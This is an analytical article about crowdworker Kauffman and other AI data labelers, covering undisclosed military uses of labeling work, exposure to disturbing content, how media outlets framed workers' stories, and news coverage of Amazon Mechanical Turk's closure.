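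404 Media's *What It's Like to Be a Data Labeler Training AI* explains that data labelers often don't know what they are working on because the work reaches them through a platform, a subcontractor or both. Even managers may not know. A former Appen employee who managed Somali teams told the Bureau's reporters that one project made him feel "part of a war somewhere", and that he couldn't get further answers.

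Workers sometimes produce data before it has a buyer. McIntyre said Appen sold some of its datasets off the shelf, and customers could do what they liked with them. A worker could opt out of military projects and transcribe an ordinary conversation, and the transcript could still end up with the Air Force. To prevent this, the platform would also have to restrict later sales.

People would also disagree about what counts as surveillance. In another GeoHIVE campaign, the crowd marked ships, aircraft, trucks and buildings for a dataset the company described as relevant to disaster response. The same labels could help train software that finds military targets.

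An alternative would be to let workers block any requester with publicly known defense contracts. This would not depend on requesters describing each task honestly. It would have kept Kauffman away from the border images, but also from the whale and tortoise tasks. Workers who need every task they can get might not be able to afford either kind of opt-out.

Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labellers Association, told the Bureau's reporters that an opt-out is not enough and that companies should also disclose who the client is and what the work is for. She said workers who find out later go on blaming themselves.

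### Disturbing images and counseling

Kauffman describes a similar feeling about the border task, which left her with "overwhelming regret and sadness". On the podcast, Rand lists "moral injury", the distress of having taken part in something one believes is wrong, among the harms data workers face. A warning about graphic content would not have helped Kauffman, because the photographs showed only sand and tracks.

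The 2023 article says that "one of us" received a task to annotate images that turned out to be graphic depictions of suicide. This must be Kauffman, since she is the Turker of the two authors. She got no warning, no offer of counseling afterward, and not even the number of a suicide hotline. The article doesn't name the requester or describe how the images affected her later.

At the July 2024 launch event, she said companies should be completely open about what a task involves, warn workers that it will be difficult, and provide mental health support. She added that in some projects companies had promised counselors who "weren't even real counselors".

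Kauffman was referring to other people's experience. Mophat Okinyi, who labeled text in Nairobi to help make ChatGPT safer, read descriptions of child rape and murder at work every day. He told the Data Workers' Inquiry that he had trouble sleeping and woke up screaming, and that his wife left because she could not cope with the change in him. When he and his colleagues asked for psychiatric support, managers told them there was no time because the targets were too high. They got one session, with a counselor he considered unqualified. When they kept asking, the company sent them to work from home.

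Kauffman has not described symptoms like these. She came across distressing material in individual tasks, and she could stop doing GeoHIVE's work when it troubled her. Okinyi had daily targets and faced the same kind of material repeatedly. Some of the Kenyan moderators had also fled violence. Fasica Gebrekidan, an Ethiopian who moderated content for the contractor Sama, wrote about colleagues from Tigray who had to moderate material about the war they had escaped.

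Adio Dinika, a DAIR researcher who interviewed workers in Nairobi, had nightmares afterward about doing the work himself. These accounts show that the work can do severe and lasting harm, but not how many data workers it affects.

The Communications Workers of America report on US data workers lists mental health protections among the benefits these workers lack. At Appen, Fairwork recorded 15 changes to working conditions, including more therapy for content moderators, a wellness program, and a standard consent process to help workers understand the risks. These three are close to what Kauffman asked for, although adopting them doesn't show that moderators' health improved.

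Okinyi, who checked the quality of other workers' labels on the ChatGPT project, gives companies another reason to act. He says people were so frustrated by their treatment that they labeled the data inaccurately.

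## How have outlets and hosts framed her story?

Kauffman has told much the same story since 2022, but writers and hosts have used it to make different points.

| Piece | Kauffman's role | Workers it concentrates on | Company reply | Backer | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vice | Worker, then organizer | Mostly Africa and South Asia | Amazon and Clickworker | None named | Transparency, better pay, more say for poorer countries |
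| Stanford Social Innovation Review | Co-author | MTurk, then Kenya, then workers in general | Only Amazon's answer to workers | Ford Foundation | Bargaining, tax incentives, basic income |
| Rand and Hendrix | Researcher and data worker | Mostly Kenya | None | Nonprofit outlet; DAIR helped run the event | Warnings, counseling, recognition of skill |
| The People's AI | Former worker and organizer | US, Latin America, Kenya, India | None in its description | Vana | Organizing, user-owned data |
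| Ally and Peter | Advocate | Gig workers "globally" | None in its description | None named | Community, fair pay, reform |

### Five pieces compared

In Vice, Xiang lets Kauffman describe the work, such as repeating a phrase six times to train voice recognition, and leaves most of the argument to academics. Laura Forlano, a design professor at the Illinois Institute of Technology, told Xiang that human labor fills the gaps where AI systems don't work as intended. Kelle Howson of Fairwork said that most workers on these platforms are in poorer countries, while most of the demand comes from richer ones. Chinasa Okolo, then a doctoral student at Cornell, compared the arrangement to colonial exploitation, though she said the physical labor was not comparable.

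The academics describe an industry that no single worker could see in full. Xiang's argument is mainly about Africa and South Asia, but the worker she quotes at length lives in the United States. Forlano's institute, the Institute of Design, described the subject as "underpaid workers in foreign countries" in *VICE cites Laura Forlano's 2020 paper* (2022). Someone who read only that notice would not expect the article to open with Kauffman.

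Besides contacting Amazon, Xiang asked Clickworker, another crowdwork platform, how its workers could report mistreatment by a client. A spokesperson said "This cannot happen with us", because workers had no contact with clients and Clickworker handled everything itself. The reply doesn't explain what workers should do if Clickworker treats them unfairly.

Kauffman had more control over Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Turk Wars*, which she wrote with Williams. After eight paragraphs on data work, they turn to AI in other workplaces. They discuss software that hires and fires people, the threat to clerical work and graphic design, and towns losing the taxes that fund schools and libraries. They want tax incentives for companies that refuse to replace workers with AI. They also want politicians to take universal basic income seriously, as long as it doesn't come at the expense of existing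 social programs.

This makes the article relevant to people who have never heard of MTurk, but some of its proposals have little to do with the problems it opens with. A basic income might let a worker turn down bad tasks, but it wouldn't get an unfair rejection reversed. By 2026 Kauffman's emphasis had changed. In her op-ed on the closure, she complains that Congress tends to focus on AI's effects on traditional workplaces and neglects the people AI systems depend on. She names Senator Ed Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal among the lawmakers who have drawn attention to data workers.

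The magazine labels *Turk Wars* "sponsored". The Ford Foundation paid for the series it belongs to, which covers the harms of the digital economy and how to build a fairer future of work. That focus may explain why Kauffman and Williams move so quickly from one platform to the whole economy. It also made a defense of MTurk unlikely, although this doesn't mean the foundation influenced what they wrote.

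The sponsor's interest is easier to see in The People's AI, a podcast presented by Vana. Vana promotes a system in which people control their own data and share in the value it creates, and the episode description includes "data sovereignty and user-owned data" as part of the long-term solution. Turkers usually label data that belongs to someone else, so owning their personal data would not raise their pay for labeling, though it could help people when companies train AI on their photographs or writing. The description doesn't attribute the idea to Kauffman, and she doesn't propose it in *Turk Wars* or her op-ed on the closure. The closest proposal in *Turk Wars* is that companies let workers and consumers opt out of data collection.

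Going by the episode's timestamps, the host, Jeff Wilser, spent about seven minutes on Kenyan moderators and trauma, and nearly nine on organizing, the Data Workers' Inquiry and unions. On the Tech Policy Press podcast, Rand left out most of the organizing, telling listeners it was "something we're not going to get into today". She said much of the launch event was about how companies exploit data workers and how workers can protect themselves, but she built her episode around question 99 of Marx's survey, which asks about workers' physical, intellectual and moral conditions of life.

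Rand's choice gave the Kenyan moderators time to explain what the work had done to them, but it could mislead listeners about Kauffman. Kauffman's first words in the episode are that working on MTurk was "very, very similar". She was answering a question about whether workers know what they are helping to make, not comparing her distress with Okinyi's. Rand also never names Turkopticon, though she says near the end that Kauffman, Okinyi and Mathenge are all trying to build unions or solidarity. The episode draws on an event for a project that Kauffman's institute helped run, and no company responds in it, so it is better evidence of what the workers said than of whether their claims are true.

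Ally and Peter give the most hopeful description. Their title is "Empowering Gig Workers in the AI Era", and they present Kauffman's campaigning and her study of geology as sources of insight. They mention low pay and the power of big technology companies only in general terms, so readers learn more about her abilities than about what she was fighting.

### Can one worker speak for the rest?

Kauffman lives in the United States and had ten years of campaign experience before she started on MTurk. This background makes her a good interviewee but an atypical data worker. Data workers with the most to lose may be the least likely to appear in coverage. Dinika said at the launch event that some of the Inquiry's participants still worked for the companies they described and would face consequences. Rand added that non-disclosure agreements made it risky for data workers to talk.

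Recent research suggests how varied data work is. For a book on the industry, Julián Posada, who teaches American studies at Yale, interviewed 38 data workers and analyzed web traffic and labeling instructions. Posada (2026) explains in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* that he set out to study Latin America but came to concentrate on Venezuela, where most of the workers he met lived. Tech Policy Press, which published both of Kauffman's 2026 op-eds, interviewed him in November. Introducing the interview, *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, Hendrix (2026) says that Venezuelans became some of the industry's most important workers during their country's economic collapse and the pandemic. He adds that gig-style terms are now spreading to doctors and lawyers. Kauffman's examples of tasks that paid a few cents may not describe what professionals do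 on newer platforms.

Kauffman answers the objection in her op-ed on the closure, writing, "My story is not unique." She is referring to others who needed flexible work and doesn't claim that all data workers had the same experience. In *Turk Wars*, she and Williams write that workers in poorer countries "fare even worse".

Her work on the Data Workers' Inquiry is a more practical answer, because it lets other workers speak about their own jobs. None of the 19 workers it lists reported from the United States, so their research adds to her account instead of repeating it. But the organizers invited them, so they are not a representative sample either, and the project describes its method as a way to turn hidden labor into a "politicized site for knowledge-making". This method can reveal problems that an outside researcher would miss, but not how common they are.

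The same difficulty affects much of what the public knows about data work. Cunyan Ma, a student who built an online map of the industry, says in Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026) that most of this knowledge comes from "anecdotal reports from authors and journalists". Ma values the detail in those reports and combines them with existing databases to show how technology companies, their intermediaries and workers are connected.

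Kauffman's account is strong evidence of how MTurk handled rejections and anonymous requesters, because those rules also applied to other workers. But her own experience isn't enough to establish what a typical worker earned or how many suffered lasting distress.

### Victims or skilled workers?

Turkers criticized their portrayal in the press long before Kauffman gave interviews. In *Stories We Tell About Labor*, Irani and Silberman (2016) looked back on years of coverage of Turkopticon, the review site they had built. They found that journalists portrayed designers and programmers as the people who could change things, and Turkers as "exploited cogs in other people's plans", with little creativity or power to act. Workers on the forum TurkerNation kept a thread called "mTurk in the Media" where they discussed articles and academic papers about themselves.

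Their criticism persuaded Irani and Silberman that even friendly coverage of the site could harm the workers it was meant to help. Their account is more believable because they were giving up some of the credit journalists had given them as the site's designers. The site also depended on workers' own efforts, and by then it had 287,000 reviews of 42,000 employers.

Some of the later coverage has the same weakness. Vice followed its 2022 article with a podcast episode whose description includes the question "why do we never hear about them?", referring to the people who teach AI. The description names Xiang, the reporter, as the guest. Kauffman uses similar language herself. She spoke to Vice of an "invisible workforce", and in 2026 she called the people behind automation "the least visible in the system". *Turk Wars* refers to an "army of data workers who are paid pennies", although it later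 describes how workers organized and won reinstatement at Appen.

When Kauffman calls workers invisible, she means that companies don't acknowledge them and the public doesn't notice them. That doesn't make them helpless or invisible to each other. She also insists that they are skilled, even in settings that focus on harm. In Rand's episode she said that what workers learn "should be recognized and it should be transferable". Camilla Salim Wagner, a junior researcher on the Inquiry, said in the same episode that every data worker eventually said they wanted more respect for their expertise. Okinyi called moderation important work and compared moderators to soldiers, who also take risks to protect other people.

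Articles about locked accounts treated workers differently. 404 Media relied on Turkopticon for evidence that the problem was widespread, and Computer Weekly used suspension reports that Turkopticon had collected. In these articles Kauffman speaks for the group, and her illness and route into the work matter much less.

Sherry Stanley presented herself similarly before Kauffman took over. Irani opens her history of Turkopticon with a statement in which Stanley mentions her farm and her chickens, then says, "Turkers know what we need from Amazon, and we're organizing to get it."

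A report on suicide images or unpaid work has to describe the harm, and leaving it out to make workers look stronger would be misleading. But if the report covers only harm, the audience doesn't learn about the workers' skills and organizing, including how they exposed the problem and what they wanted done about it.

### Reports of the closure

News reports of MTurk's closure quoted Pawloski, a worker. CNBC interviewed her, and The Next Web and TechRepublic repeated her comments without quoting Kauffman. All three reports therefore rely on one interview for the workers' side.

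TechRepublic treats the closure mainly as a change in the market. It first discusses the problem businesses face in finding a replacement service, then workers' loss of income. The Next Web says more about Pawloski's life, including the job she lost in 2012, and points out that Amazon had not offered European workers anything. It also quotes a spokesperson saying Amazon remained focused on "delivering the best possible experience" for its customers.

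Both articles cite a 2023 Swiss study that found up to 46% of Turkers used AI to complete tasks. This finding matters to clients who pay for human judgment, and it helps explain why MTurk was losing its purpose. Kauffman doesn't mention it in her op-ed.

TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* begins with the closing date, the 500,000 registered workers and examples of their work. This is close to how Amazon advertised the service, as a "global, on-demand, 24x7 workforce". Schlosser's GeekWire article *‘Losing a piece of my life’* (2026), published the day before the closure, instead quotes a worker in its headline, and its summary describes nostalgia and anxiety in online forums.

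Pawloski gave her own account in *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, published by In These Times two weeks after the closure. She calls the closure "bittersweet, but not unexpected". Her first job, in 2008, was to tag photographs with keywords. She later said "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times in a day, and was fairly sure the client was Google. She recalls moderation work that exposed many Turkers to hundreds of disturbing images, including beheadings. She also remembers laughing with other workers about their favorite jobs. One of hers was marking brick kilns on satellite images to help track child labor.

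Kauffman's border-crossing task also used images taken from above, but Pawloski's example shows that a worker could take pride in the same kind of work if they believed in its purpose.

The two women blame Amazon for many of the same problems, including low pay and unexplained suspensions. But Kauffman looks to Congress for a remedy, while In These Times puts more weight on workers' own power. According to the subheading of Pawloski's article, human labor fueled the rise of AI and "can also be used to halt it". She writes that Amazon wanted Turkers to be anonymous and apart, but "we still found each other".

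By her count, Turkopticon has helped more than 1,000 workers fix mistaken suspensions and has collected over half a million reviews of requesters. In August, The Next Web had asked whether Turkopticon's advocacy would extend to other platforms as work moved there. Pawloski writes that the group had already extended its support as data workers moved to MTurk's competitors.
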